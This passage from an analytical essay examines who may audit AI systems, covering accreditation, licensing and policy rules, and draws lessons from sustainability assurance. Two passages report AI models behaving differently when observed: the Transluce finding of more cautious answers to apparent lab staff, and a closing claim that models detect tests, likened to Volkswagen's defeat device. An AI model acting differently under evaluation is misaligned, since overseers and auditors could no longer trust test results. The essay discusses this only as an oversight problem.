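The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could include both accountancy firms and research organisations like METR, and it excludes almost no one except the company's own staff. The accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump told reporters that it was morally binding.

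The wording changed in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. The statement drops the word "evaluator" and describes a different job. Accountants routinely check whether a company's controls work, whereas monitoring a model's safety sounds more like continuous testing by data scientists. The White House may have been summarising loosely, but a company can now find support for hiring either an accounting firm or one that tests models.

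According to Stan, the companies must hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, but they have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for those controls in place. An accountant who starts work in December will therefore have no agreed criteria to test against. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

In 2023, seven companies had made equally vague voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Some called for third-party oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted that they did not say who would do the auditing.

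According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the evaluator METR now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face. None of the four is an accountancy firm. Anthropic also set the criteria for evaluators. It wants them to know how to assess frontier models and how such assessments go wrong, to hold no equity in the company, and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

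Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on the definition. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Claude, so Accenture stands to earn money from the models it evaluates. That income may be small relative to the rest of Accenture's revenue, in which case Anthropic's criterion would allow it, but an accountancy firm's independence rules might not.

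Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Krywko's interviews in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* give some reasons for doubt. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, expects evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to the Friday drinks to become too friendly with staff to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and it is hard to see how a company could provide that access without risking capture.

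Employee-like access might affect the measurements. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied the user's apparent identity. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who appears to be an employee could see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

Chiodo's test for who may audit would be much stricter than the accord's, and hardly any firm whose staff all come from one occupation would pass it. He wants audit teams to have the same roles as the development team, because he thinks a role missing from the audit team cannot be audited.

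Desai, whose firm Schellman sells such assessments, objects that the accord defines neither independence nor qualifications. Two companies could therefore satisfy it with assessments of very different rigour. A company might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a narrow scope and let customers mistake the result for a general endorsement. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' work. Desai also argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

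Such rules would probably bring Schellman business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, is open about this commercial interest and argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The interest gives more reason to question the remedy than to question the complaint, since anyone can check the complaint by reading two pages and looking for a definition.

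### Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006

Accreditation already exists for one narrow kind of AI audit, which checks an organisation's AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation governs its AI. To meet the standard, an organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, act on what it finds, and keep checking.

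If the bank wanted a certificate, it would hire a certification body, whose auditors would read the bank's documents and then visit to see whether staff followed them. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, checks the certification body, partly by sending an assessor to watch its auditors at work.

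ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A certification body must define what its people need to know about AI and show that those who plan audits, carry them out and decide on certificates know it. The audit team can pool its knowledge, so an experienced quality auditor can bring along a data scientist. Under the general standard, such a technical expert cannot act as an auditor and must work alongside one, which is subordination in Abbott's sense, as in the accountants' use of experts.

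The general standard is stricter about conflicts of interest than the White House accord. A certification body may not sell management-system consultancy, so it cannot design the bank's procedures one year and certify them the next.

These rules favour firms that already certify information security or quality management. Such firms have the committees, complaints procedures and accreditation records that the standards require, and mainly need to add knowledge of AI. METR knows far more about frontier models than most of these firms, but it could not issue an accredited certificate without becoming a different kind of organisation. A sociologist could join an audit team as a technical expert if the certification body thought it needed one.

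National standards bodies write these standards through an ISO and IEC committee on AI. Britain's member, BSI, also has a business that sells certification, so it helps write the entry rules for a market in which it competes. Companies and academics also take part in the committee, but people refused loans by an AI system rarely have the time or money to attend.

Schellman's certification company gave Anthropic an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, six months before the entry rules in ISO/IEC 42006 were published. An early certificate is not necessarily worse, because the general standard for certifiers already applied. But buyers comparing certificates need to know which competence rules the certifier followed.

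A certificate would be evidence that the bank had made somebody responsible for monitoring the loan agent and had considered how refusals affect applicants. A good auditor might notice if nobody was comparing approval rates between groups. But the certificate covers how the bank manages AI, not the AI itself, so it would not be evidence that any of the agent's decisions were sound.

### Notified bodies and evaluators in the European Union

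EU law requires an outside check for some products, which only notified bodies may carry out. Under the AI Act, a notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses and of that company's competitors. It may not sell consultancy on such systems, and it must carry liability insurance. It also needs permanent access to enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI. It can subcontract tasks but remains responsible for them. National authorities decide which applicants qualify.

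This favours the TÜV organisations and other inspectors that already act as notified bodies for other products. Because legal and scientific staff are required, a pure engineering firm would have to broaden its team. An academic group that audits systems in its spare time could not realistically qualify.

But the loan agent would not need a notified body. The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but the version adopted in 2024 lets the supplier carry out the conformity assessment itself. Outside checks are mainly for certain biometric systems and for AI in products that already needed them, such as many medical devices. For most other high-risk uses, the supplier's own staff do the assessment. The bank can use engineers, lawyers or anyone else it employs, and no outside occupation has a claim to examine the agent before it goes into use.

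The most capable general-purpose models come under different rules. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for the European Commission, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show how they will meet their duties under the Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks signatories to have external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. These evaluators must be independent, and they must also:

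- have significant expertise in the risk under examination, and skill and experience in evaluating models;
- have adequate information security;
- agree to protect commercial secrets that they need to see.

These criteria fit METR, SecureBio or a security firm such as Irregular well. An accountancy firm could meet them only by hiring evaluators, since professional standards, peer review and experience of giving formal opinions don't count towards them. The criteria also include no outside body to confirm an evaluator's claims about itself, so the company hiring the evaluator is the first to judge whether the evaluator meets them.

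A signatory does not need external evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The code gives a 20-business-day public call as an example of such a search. The search exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it could reward a company for offering poor access or a low fee, because fewer evaluators would then apply.

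EU rules have thus favoured different occupations for different work. The AI Act's product checks suit inspectors, the code suits model evaluators, and the Digital Services Act audits went mostly to the Big Four. EU lawmakers did not have to choose one occupation for AI as a whole, and a notified body, an evaluator and an accountant who examine the same company are not required to share their findings.

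### Certificates and restricted words

In 2025 ISACA launched Advanced in AI Audit, a certificate for individuals with an exam on AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. At launch it was open only to people with an existing audit qualification, such as ISACA's own CISA, the Institute of Internal Auditors' CIA or an American CPA licence.

An accountant who has never trained a model can study for one more exam, but a data scientist who has evaluated dozens of models must become an auditor before taking it. CISA normally requires five years' relevant work, although education can replace some of it. ISACA therefore treats auditing as the foundation and AI as an additional subject, just as its AI security certificate builds on existing security qualifications.

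ISACA has a sensible reason to build its AI credential on credentials that its members already hold, since some of New York's bias auditors apparently lacked an auditor's basic habits. But the subject doesn't require people to earn credentials in that order, and the privacy association IAPP lets anyone take its exam in AI governance. ISACA also has a commercial reason, because it earns money from exams and membership.

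No law requires the ISACA certificate, so it will exclude people only if buyers or employers start to ask for it. A bank that doesn't know how to judge an AI auditor might well ask for a familiar credential in its tender.

Restrictions on words work differently because they can have the force of law. "Assurance" is a regulated term in some places, which is why Supkis Cheek uses the term "evaluation report". In the United States, state accountancy laws generally reserve attestation reports under the AICPA's standards for licensed CPA firms. A security company can test the same controls, and may know more about them, but it cannot issue a SOC 2 report. The AICPA helps write the model law on which many states base these rules, so the profession has had a large part in writing the rules that protect it.

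In most places, the law does not protect the title "AI auditor", so anyone can use it. The White House's promise of an "external auditor" therefore guarantees less than readers may assume if they associate auditors with company accounts.

American states allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, so a data scientist who tells a bank that its refusal letters comply with Regulation B risks giving unauthorised legal advice. The data scientist can more safely report whether the letters contain the items on an agreed list. The lawyer therefore says what the law requires and someone else checks the letters against the list, even if that is not the best way to find what is wrong with them.

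These restrictions limit what people may call a report more than what they may examine. Anyone the bank lets in can examine the six faults in the loan agent. But if the bank's customers or regulators require a report with a protected name, the occupation that owns the name signs it. Other occupations then work as its subcontractors or write a separate report that fewer people read.

### The British roadmap

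In its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government considered registering or certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. Accreditation needs a settled standard to check firms against, and few existed for testing AI. The government saw more promise in professional certification, but thought it was also too early for that.

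As a first step, it promised to convene a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills assurers need, and guidance on the information companies should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance techniques.

The roadmap itself excludes nobody. Unlike ISACA's approach, a skills framework could open the work to anyone who can show the right abilities, whatever their occupation. But it could also just describe the training of whichever professional bodies have the most seats in the consortium. The government had good reason to move slowly, since a premature certificate would give buyers confidence in skills that nobody yet knew how to test.

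Waiting also has a drawback, because other bodies write entry rules in the meantime. Less than a year after the roadmap, CREST opened its accreditation for firms that test AI, with penetration testing as the entry route. If British buyers get used to asking for CREST accreditation, a later government scheme will have to accommodate security testers' definition of the work.

### Licences for verifiers in the United States

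American proposals to license AI auditors go back to at least 2021, when the researcher Deborah Raji presented a plan, described in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, for an independent board to certify auditors, set their standards and oversee their audits. Regulators would help certified auditors get data from companies.

The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress, includes a licence that a government official would grant. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

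The bill would require two outside checks, depending on a developer's size. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives these thresholds, measured over the previous 36 months:

| Developer | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
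| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |

Both checks apply only to companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. A company that built a dangerous model with less computing power would face neither check.

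*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would not require the yearly auditor to hold a licence. It requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accountancy firm could probably qualify by hiring a few such people. Accountants would also recognise much of the bill's language. The auditor must use "generally accepted auditing approaches", assess the company's internal controls in detail, and name a lead auditor who signs the result. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings.

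One provision lets a developer, for security reasons, restrict how auditors take notes or copy documents and insist that they read material on its premises. This could cause trouble for accountants, who keep records of their evidence partly so that a reviewer can check their work later. If the records stay with the developer, the reviewer may need the developer's permission too.

The second check is harder to qualify to perform. Only a licensed "independent verification organisation" could assess whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The bill therefore leaves the choice between occupations to whoever drafts those rules. A licence holder could subcontract parts of the assessment to specialists but would remain fully responsible for it. The licence holder would have jurisdiction, and specialists would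 work under it, much as data scientists work under accountants today.

Under this assessment's unusual standard, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of incident. Security testers and data scientists can supply evidence about the risk. None of the occupations that want the work has special training in weighing that risk against a model's benefits, and licensing could not fix this because no method for doing so exists.

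OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The advocacy group Fathom favours combining competition with licensing because verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. The bill also requires Congress's auditors to report each year on whether verifiers remain independent of the AI industry. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, written for an accounting trade paper, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. A licence would do little to help a verifier who lacked those records.

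In October 2026 Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describe how it differs:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A licence from the Commerce Department to assess adequacy | Registration with the department, with evaluators certifying themselves |
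| Standards for evaluators | Written by the department | None, and the department may not set any |
| Evaluator finds an imminent risk | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Blocking a model | The department issues an order | The department must persuade a federal court |

Anthropic's draft would let almost anyone audit. Like the FRONTIER Act's rules for its yearly audit, it lets the company pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But the company can still choose whoever seems least likely to cause trouble. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects auditors to compete by offering the "least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

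Requiring evaluators to register, but not to hold a licence, has some merit. Small research groups would not have to spend months proving themselves to officials who may know less about frontier models than they do, and a badly drafted licence could exclude METR while admitting firms that have never tested a model. These are reasons to start with a light requirement, but not to forbid the department to raise it later, when it has seen which evaluators do careful work.

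Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from the government, though he credits it with good provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the passage on overriding state laws and suggested later proposals would address some of the other problems.

Both bills would stop states from setting their own requirements for outside evaluation of frontier models, so the federal rule on who may evaluate them, strict or loose, would be the only one. The FRONTIER Act would at least let the Under Secretary revise the licensing rules.

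Both bills concentrate on disasters and barely concern the people the loan agent refused. This focus makes it easier for experts in biology, cyber security and loss of control to qualify, and gives social scientists little to do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

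### What the requirements have in common

These rules mostly let the company under review choose its examiner. Licensing and accreditation narrow the choice, but the company still selects and pays the examiner. Independence rules cover shareholdings, consultancy and fees that depend on the result. They do much less to prevent a client from replacing a demanding auditor, as X replaced FTI.

The entry tests also mainly assess candidates' qualifications, experience, staff and written procedures. None requires a candidate to examine a system with known faults and find them. ISO accreditation comes closest, because an assessor watches real audits before the auditor is admitted, but an assessor who sees a team follow its procedure may not know what the team missed. The FRONTIER Act's power to revoke a licence could address failures, but only after they had happened and somebody had traced them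 to the verifier.

As a result, occupations that already have a body to write standards, run exams or issue accreditation start with an advantage that may have little to do with AI. Accountants, product inspectors and security testers all have such bodies. The data scientists who evaluate frontier models influence companies' own criteria and the EU's code, but no comparable body licenses them. Social scientists have neither that influence nor a licensing body, and none of these rules reserves a place for them or for the people an AI system affects.

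The rules are easy for the bank to satisfy. The American measures concern frontier developers, the EU lets the supplier assess its own loan agent, and ISO certification is voluntary. Unless a customer or a regulator demands more, the bank can run the agent for a year with all six faults without having to let an outsider examine it.

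## What earlier contests over assurance work show about quality

Suppose the bank still wanted an outsider to examine the loan agent, and wanted one from the occupation that does the best work. No published study seems to have compared what accountants, engineers and data scientists find when they examine the same AI system. The audits under the EU's Digital Services Act come closest, but each firm audited different platforms.

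More evidence comes from sustainability assurance, which checks the figures companies publish on matters such as carbon emissions, waste and staff. In most countries anyone may offer this service, so accountants compete with engineers and consultants for the work. Researchers have spent two decades trying to find out who does it better.

### Who gets the work

The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) tracks the sustainability assurance market in its State of Play series with two other accountancy bodies, the AICPA and CIMA. The latest edition covers about 1,400 of the largest companies in 22 jurisdictions. Morrison (2026), in *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve*, reports that 75% of those that published sustainability information in 2024 had an outsider check at least some of it, up from 51% in 2019.

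Audit firms have held a little over half of the sustainability assurance market for years. Their share was 57% in 2021, according to IFAC's *Deep Dive Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2023). It fell from 58% in 2022 to 55% in 2023, according to Accounting Today's *More companies get assurance on sustainability reporting*, and rose to 59% in 2024. The share varied widely by country, and in 2021 other providers led in seven jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan and the United States.

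American audit firms increased their share of assurance reports from 28% to 32% in 2024, but Morrison points out that part of the rise came from other providers issuing fewer reports per company. An engineering firm that merges three reports for one client into one loses share even if it does the same amount of work.

Where a company publishes its sustainability figures also affects whom it hires to check them. Companies that put the figures in their annual reports overwhelmingly use their financial auditor, according to IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026). In the United States, separate sustainability reports are still the most common format, which probably helps engineers and consultants get the work. If a regulator told banks to describe their AI systems in their annual reports, accountants might get much of the work of checking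 those descriptions, even if no one had shown that they do it better.

In the same publication, the AICPA's Susan Coffey calls the growing use of audit firms "a good sign for capital markets and investors". The market shares do not support that judgement, because they show only whom companies hired, not the quality of the work.

### Scoring the assurer's statement

Outsiders rarely see an assurer's working papers, so many researchers have graded the short statement the assurer publishes. *Sustainability Assurance Quality*, a review of 91 papers by Xu, Hay and Harrison, traces the usual method to a 2005 list of 21 elements, such as whom the statement addresses and what it says about the assurer's independence. Later researchers gave points for each element and treated the total as a measure of quality.

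Findings on quality conflict. In some studies, the Big Four scored highest, followed by smaller accountancy firms and then other providers, but in another the Big Four scored lower. In Britain and Germany, accountants scored lower on average than other providers and used a narrower range of methods.

Even consistent results would have shown little about the quality of the work, because the score measures what an assurer discloses rather than what the assurer finds. An accountant who missed the lapse in the bank's sign-off but wrote a complete statement would score higher than an engineer who found the lapse and described it in two paragraphs.

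### Counting corrected errors

Restatements, in which a company corrects a figure it published earlier, are a more demanding measure. *Sustainability assurance's link to reporting quality* (Journal of Accountancy, 2019) summarises a study by Chen, Ballou and colleagues of 2,339 sustainability reports from 42 countries. Outsiders had checked 848 of the reports, and accountancy firms did 530 of those checks. Companies later restated 472 of the 2,339, mostly because they had changed a definition or a method of calculation.

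The odds that a company corrected an error were 1.87 times as high with assurance as without it, and 2.08 times as high with an accountant as with another assurer. Chen and colleagues found no link between other assurers and the correction of errors. The flavour and fragrance company Givaudan credited EY's assurance work with finding errors in its environmental figures for 2014.

This is probably the best evidence for the accountants, but it rests on few reports. The comparison uses only restatements made purely to correct errors. These were 12% of the 472, or about 57 reports, and some may have had no assurer. Two of the four authors also hold professorships named after EY and Deloitte, and the summary appeared in the AICPA's magazine.

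Restatements are also an ambiguous sign of assurance quality. In financial auditing, researchers usually treat a restatement as a sign that the earlier audit failed. Chen and colleagues treat it as an improvement, because somebody found the mistake and the company admitted it. But the number of corrections depends on both how many errors there were and what share of them the assurer caught. An assurer who catches two errors out of ten produces the same count as one who catches two out of two.

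Chen and colleagues add that companies with accountants had fewer errors in later years, and credit the accountants with preventing them. More corrections at first and fewer later therefore both count in the accountants' favour. Both interpretations could be right if the accountants cleared up a backlog, but the same pattern would appear if they checked thoroughly once and then became less careful.

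*Choice of Assurance Provider and Impact on Quality of Sustainability Reporting* (Bentley-Goode, Simnett and colleagues, 2024), which used data from 32 countries, also found more corrections of earlier errors where accountants did the checking. Assurance by either kind of provider was associated with fuller use of the main reporting guidelines. Bentley-Goode and colleagues suggest from these results that other assurers attend more to the quantity of disclosure, while accountants attend to both quantity and quality. Among accountancy firms, it made little difference whether the firm also audited the company's accounts, which counts against the idea that accountants do well because they already know the client's books.

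### Comparing emissions with an estimate

Gipper, Sequeira and Shi estimated each company's carbon emissions from its industry and level of production, then measured how far the published figure was from the estimate, instead of relying on restatements (Gelfand, 2024, *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators' Attention*). Assurance improved the figures by 26% for emissions from sources the company owns or controls, and by 34% for emissions from producing the energy it buys. More thorough assurance had a larger effect.

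The study compares checked figures with unchecked ones but does not compare accountants with engineers. However, Gelfand also reports that accountancy firms handled less than 20% of the assured reports from large American companies in 2020, and that environmental engineers and consultants handled most of the rest. The engineers and consultants therefore probably contributed more to the American improvement than accountants did. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that only accountants help to catch errors, unless the other assurers had improved since the early 2010s or were preventing errors before publication, which a count of restatements would miss.

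This measure is imperfect, since an unusually efficient factory will appear to be underreporting. It is still closer to what a buyer wants to know than a study of investors' reactions. Datt, Segara and Yang (2025), in *Do Carbon Assurance Providers Play a Strategic Role*, found that lower emissions went with a lower cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand, and that the link was stronger when an accountant had checked the emissions. That may be because investors have good reasons to trust accountants, or because they trust them out of habit.

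### Why the choice of assurer confuses the comparison

A problem with all of these studies is that companies choose their own assurers. Xu and colleagues report that companies with large assets, low debt and a strong commitment to social responsibility are more likely to choose accountants, although the link with size disappears in the United States. Such companies may also keep better records and be more willing to admit mistakes.

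An invented case shows how far this could distort the results. Suppose careful companies correct an error in 10% of their reports and other companies in 4%, whoever does the checking. If 80% of the accountants' clients are careful, against 30% of the engineers' clients, the share of reports with a correction will be:

- accountants: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 4% = 8.8%
- engineers: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 4% = 5.8%

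The accountants appear to be 50% better, although the two occupations do identical work. Researchers can adjust for a company's size and debt, but they cannot observe how much it wants its errors found.

Some companies buy assurance when they are in trouble, so the distortion can also make an assurance firm that specialises in such clients look worse than it is. Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2026) studied 480 climate controversies between 2012 and 2021. Companies underreported their emissions in the four years after a controversy and also bought more assurance, but the assurance alone did not reduce the underreporting.

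Gelfand reports that assurance improved carbon figures even more in countries that make it compulsory, such as France, Italy and Spain. This is firmer evidence that checking helps, because companies there can't choose whether to hire an assurer, although they can still choose which one.

Technical training also doesn't protect an assurer from pressure by the client. Carbon-offset projects sell credits for emissions they claim to have prevented, and each project's developer selects and pays the auditor. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) describes University of Pennsylvania research on 95 projects already known to have claimed too many credits. According to the climate news site Drilled, 21 of the 33 auditors approved by the registry Verra took part in 305 audits of these projects, and Verra's staff reviewed the results.

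The study covered projects picked from those that had gone wrong, so it cannot show how often such auditors fail. It does show that repeated audits by different firms can all miss the same kind of fault when the firms share an incentive. Frontier AI companies also choose and pay most of their outside assessors, so this lesson applies to them with little change.

### Accountants and scientists on one team

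Experiments avoid the problem of client choice because the researcher decides who works on what. The most relevant ones concern greenhouse-gas assurance, which requires both accounting and science. The international standard calls for mixed teams that discuss, at the planning stage, where the client's figures are most likely to be wrong.

Ekasingh (2015), in *Examining the Performance of Multidisciplinary Greenhouse Gas Assurance Engagement Teams*, tested three ways of organising that task:

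- **Nominal teams:** accountants and non-accountants work separately, and somebody combines their lists of risks.
- **Review teams:** one member draws up the list and another reviews it.
- **Interacting teams:** the members draw up the list together.

Accountants and non-accountants thought of different types of risk, which supports having both on a team. But the teams gained nothing from working through the task together. Nominal and review teams did about equally well. Ekasingh suggests that some of the benefit of varied knowledge disappears when members have to discuss and reconcile their views.

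At the bank, an accountant and an engineer working separately might each list eight risks in the loan agent, with two in common, for a total of 14. If they instead write one list together and the accountant begins with the sign-off, the engineer may never mention the payment system's timeouts, and they could list only ten.

People who do this work view discussion more favourably. In another part of the thesis, Ekasingh asked greenhouse-gas assurers to recall past engagements. They rated their teams as more effective when members had sufficiently explained their different perspectives to one another, and they were more likely to report such explanation in teams with more varied education. In larger teams, however, they were less likely to feel there had been enough time for discussion. *The Effect of Diversity and the Mediating Role of Elaboration*, a 2019 article by Ekasingh, Roger Simnett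 and Wendy Green, used the same approach.

The two results do not necessarily conflict. The assurers rated whole engagements from memory, and a pleasant discussion may feel more productive than it was. The experiment covered only listing risks, which people can do alone. Later in an engagement, someone has to decide whether a colleague's evidence is convincing, which is difficult without talking to them.

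*Biased evidence processing by multidisciplinary greenhouse gas assurance teams* (Kim, Green and Johnstone, 2016) examined that later stage, in which members weigh evidence from the firm's own experts and judge how likely a misstatement is. Xu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that bias can arise between members from science and those from accounting. A mixed team can therefore reach the wrong conclusion even when one member has found the fault, if the others give that member's evidence too little weight.

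Who leads the team matters for the same reason. Xu and colleagues report that in accountancy firms, accountants typically lead greenhouse-gas teams that also include engineers and environmental specialists. Leadership was less settled in Australia, where the government spent years trying to register a pool of greenhouse and energy auditors and set up mixed teams. In *Competing for the leading role*, Xu and Andrew trace the resulting rivalry between professions from 2007 to 2019.

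These findings probably carry over to AI fairly well, since they concern how people from different occupations work together rather than what they examine. AI teams may even find working together harder. Members of a greenhouse-gas team at least agree that they are checking a quantity of gas, whereas an accountant and a sociologist looking at the loan agent may not agree on what would count as a fault. As an easy precaution, everyone could write down the risks they see before the first meeting.

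### A standard open to every profession

Standard-setters have responded to the rivalry by trying to hold all assurers to the same rules. In November 2024, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which also wrote ISAE 3000, published ISSA 5000, a standard for sustainability assurance. It takes effect on 15 December 2026. Both accountants and non-accountants can use it if they follow ethical rules and quality controls at least as demanding as those for accountants.

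The standard calls for a team that knows both assurance and the subject, and that brings in experts where it lacks knowledge. So it regulates the work but, like New York's bias-audit law, does not reserve it for one occupation.

Competing providers can work differently even when the same standard is open to all of them. Journal of Accountancy's *How firms are helping smooth sustainability reporting* reports that 99% of audit firms' engagements in 2023 applied ISAE 3000 or a similar standard, against 38% of those by other providers, although they could also use ISAE 3000. Xu and colleagues note that the IAASB has no legal power to make other professions follow the accountants' code of ethics. A professional body can discipline an accountant who breaks the code, but a different body would have to discipline an engineering consultancy, and in many countries none has taken on that role.

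The standard also reflects the habits of the occupation that wrote it. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) describes several hypothetical engagements and gives a suitable report for each, so an engineer who adopts the standard will write a report very like an accountant's opinion. Accountants control the method while others practise it, which is close to what Abbott calls intellectual jurisdiction.

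Xu and colleagues point out that ISSA 5000 concentrates on investors and does not make consulting the people affected one of its principles. A rival standard, AA1000AS, does include that principle. If an AI standard were modelled on ISSA 5000, an assurer at the bank could comply with it fully without speaking to any of the applicants the bank had refused.

### Environmental audit in the 1990s

Accountants had tried to enter an engineers' field before. Environmental audits began in American industry in the 1970s, when engineers, scientists and lawyers checked whether factories were obeying new pollution laws. Michael Power's *Expertise and the Construction of Relevance* (1997) described how accountants came to present such audits as work for them.

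Power argues that accountants' skills were not obviously relevant to the environment, and that accountants had to make them relevant by redescribing the task. They could not claim to know more than a chemist about what was in a river. But in the early 1990s a British standard and an EU scheme directed attention to environmental management systems, meaning the policies, records and responsibilities through which a company deals with pollution. Accountants already examined similar systems. They could also point out that financial auditors routinely use experts, such as valuers, and remain in charge of the audit, and the chemist became another of these experts.

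The redescription helped others at least as much. After an international standard for environmental management systems appeared in 1996, inspection and certification bodies, which could also examine systems, issued most of the certificates. Accountants found more work checking published sustainability reports.

The same change is happening in AI, with management-system certificates under ISO/IEC 42001. Power's history explains how an occupation can win such work, but it does not compare how much pollution the accountants and the chemists would have found.

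### The WebTrust seal

In 1997 the American and Canadian accountancy bodies launched WebTrust, a seal for online shops. Shoppers were nervous about sending card details to strangers, and the accountants thought their reputation for independence would reassure them. A shop could display the seal on its website if it passed an accountant's examination of its business practices, order handling and protection of customers' information. It had to be re-examined regularly to keep the seal.

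Few shops bought the accountants' seal. Yves Gendron and Michael Barrett's *Professionalization in Action* (2004) describes how the accountants tried to build support for it and kept changing the product when support did not come, turning from shoppers towards business customers. Rival seals cost much less, and shoppers had little way to tell from the logos that the accountants' seal involved more work. Well-known shops hardly needed a seal, which left the unknown shops as the likelier buyers, but they could seldom afford an accountant.

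Part of WebTrust survived. The makers of the main web browsers require certification authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, to pass regular audits, and a version of WebTrust is one of the audits the browser makers accept. The accountants also merged the seal's criteria with those of a related service, and the result became the basis of SOC 2, which large customers now routinely demand from their suppliers. The method had changed much less than the buyers had, and it sold once companies with the power to refuse business asked for it.

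The new AI certificates face the same test. Applicants for a small loan are unlikely to choose a bank because its AI agent has passed an accountant's examination. An insurer or a large corporate customer might require such an examination, which would create a market for it, but that requirement would be no better evidence of quality than the browsers' demand was.

### Emissions and models

Evidence from sustainability assurance is least helpful on the technical part of AI assurance, because emissions are easier to check than a model's behaviour. Burning a litre of diesel releases about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If a delivery company bought and burned 100,000 litres last year, its vans emitted about 270 tonnes, and a published figure of 150 tonnes is wrong. An accountant can confirm the litres from invoices, and an engineer can confirm the conversion. Gipper and colleagues could build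 their yardstick because emissions follow production fairly closely. The loan agent's size and the number of applications it reads don't show how many people it ought to refuse.

Unlike last year's emissions, the bank's agent can also change during the audit, because the bank may replace the model behind it before the auditor finishes the report.

The larger difference is that recent AI models often detect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do, whereas the emissions from burning diesel do not depend on whether an auditor is watching. Companies do report emissions strategically, as the underreporting after controversies shows, but the deception is in their figures, and an assurer with access to the fuel invoices can uncover it. An AI model's test results may be misleading even if everyone at the company is honest.

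Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and reduced the exhaust's nitrogen oxides until the test was over. The cars passed official inspections for years. In 2014, researchers exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. This took engineering skill, but the official laboratories also had engineers and had kept testing the cars in the conditions the software was built to recognise.

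## Ways to divide the work, compared by the faults they would find

Volkswagen's emissions cheating got past laboratories with qualified engineers, so qualifications alone are a poor basis for comparing ways to divide AI assurance work. Comparing the faults each arrangement would find is more useful. Which faults it finds depends on who chooses what to look for and what happens to the findings.

### What a rigorous assessment requires

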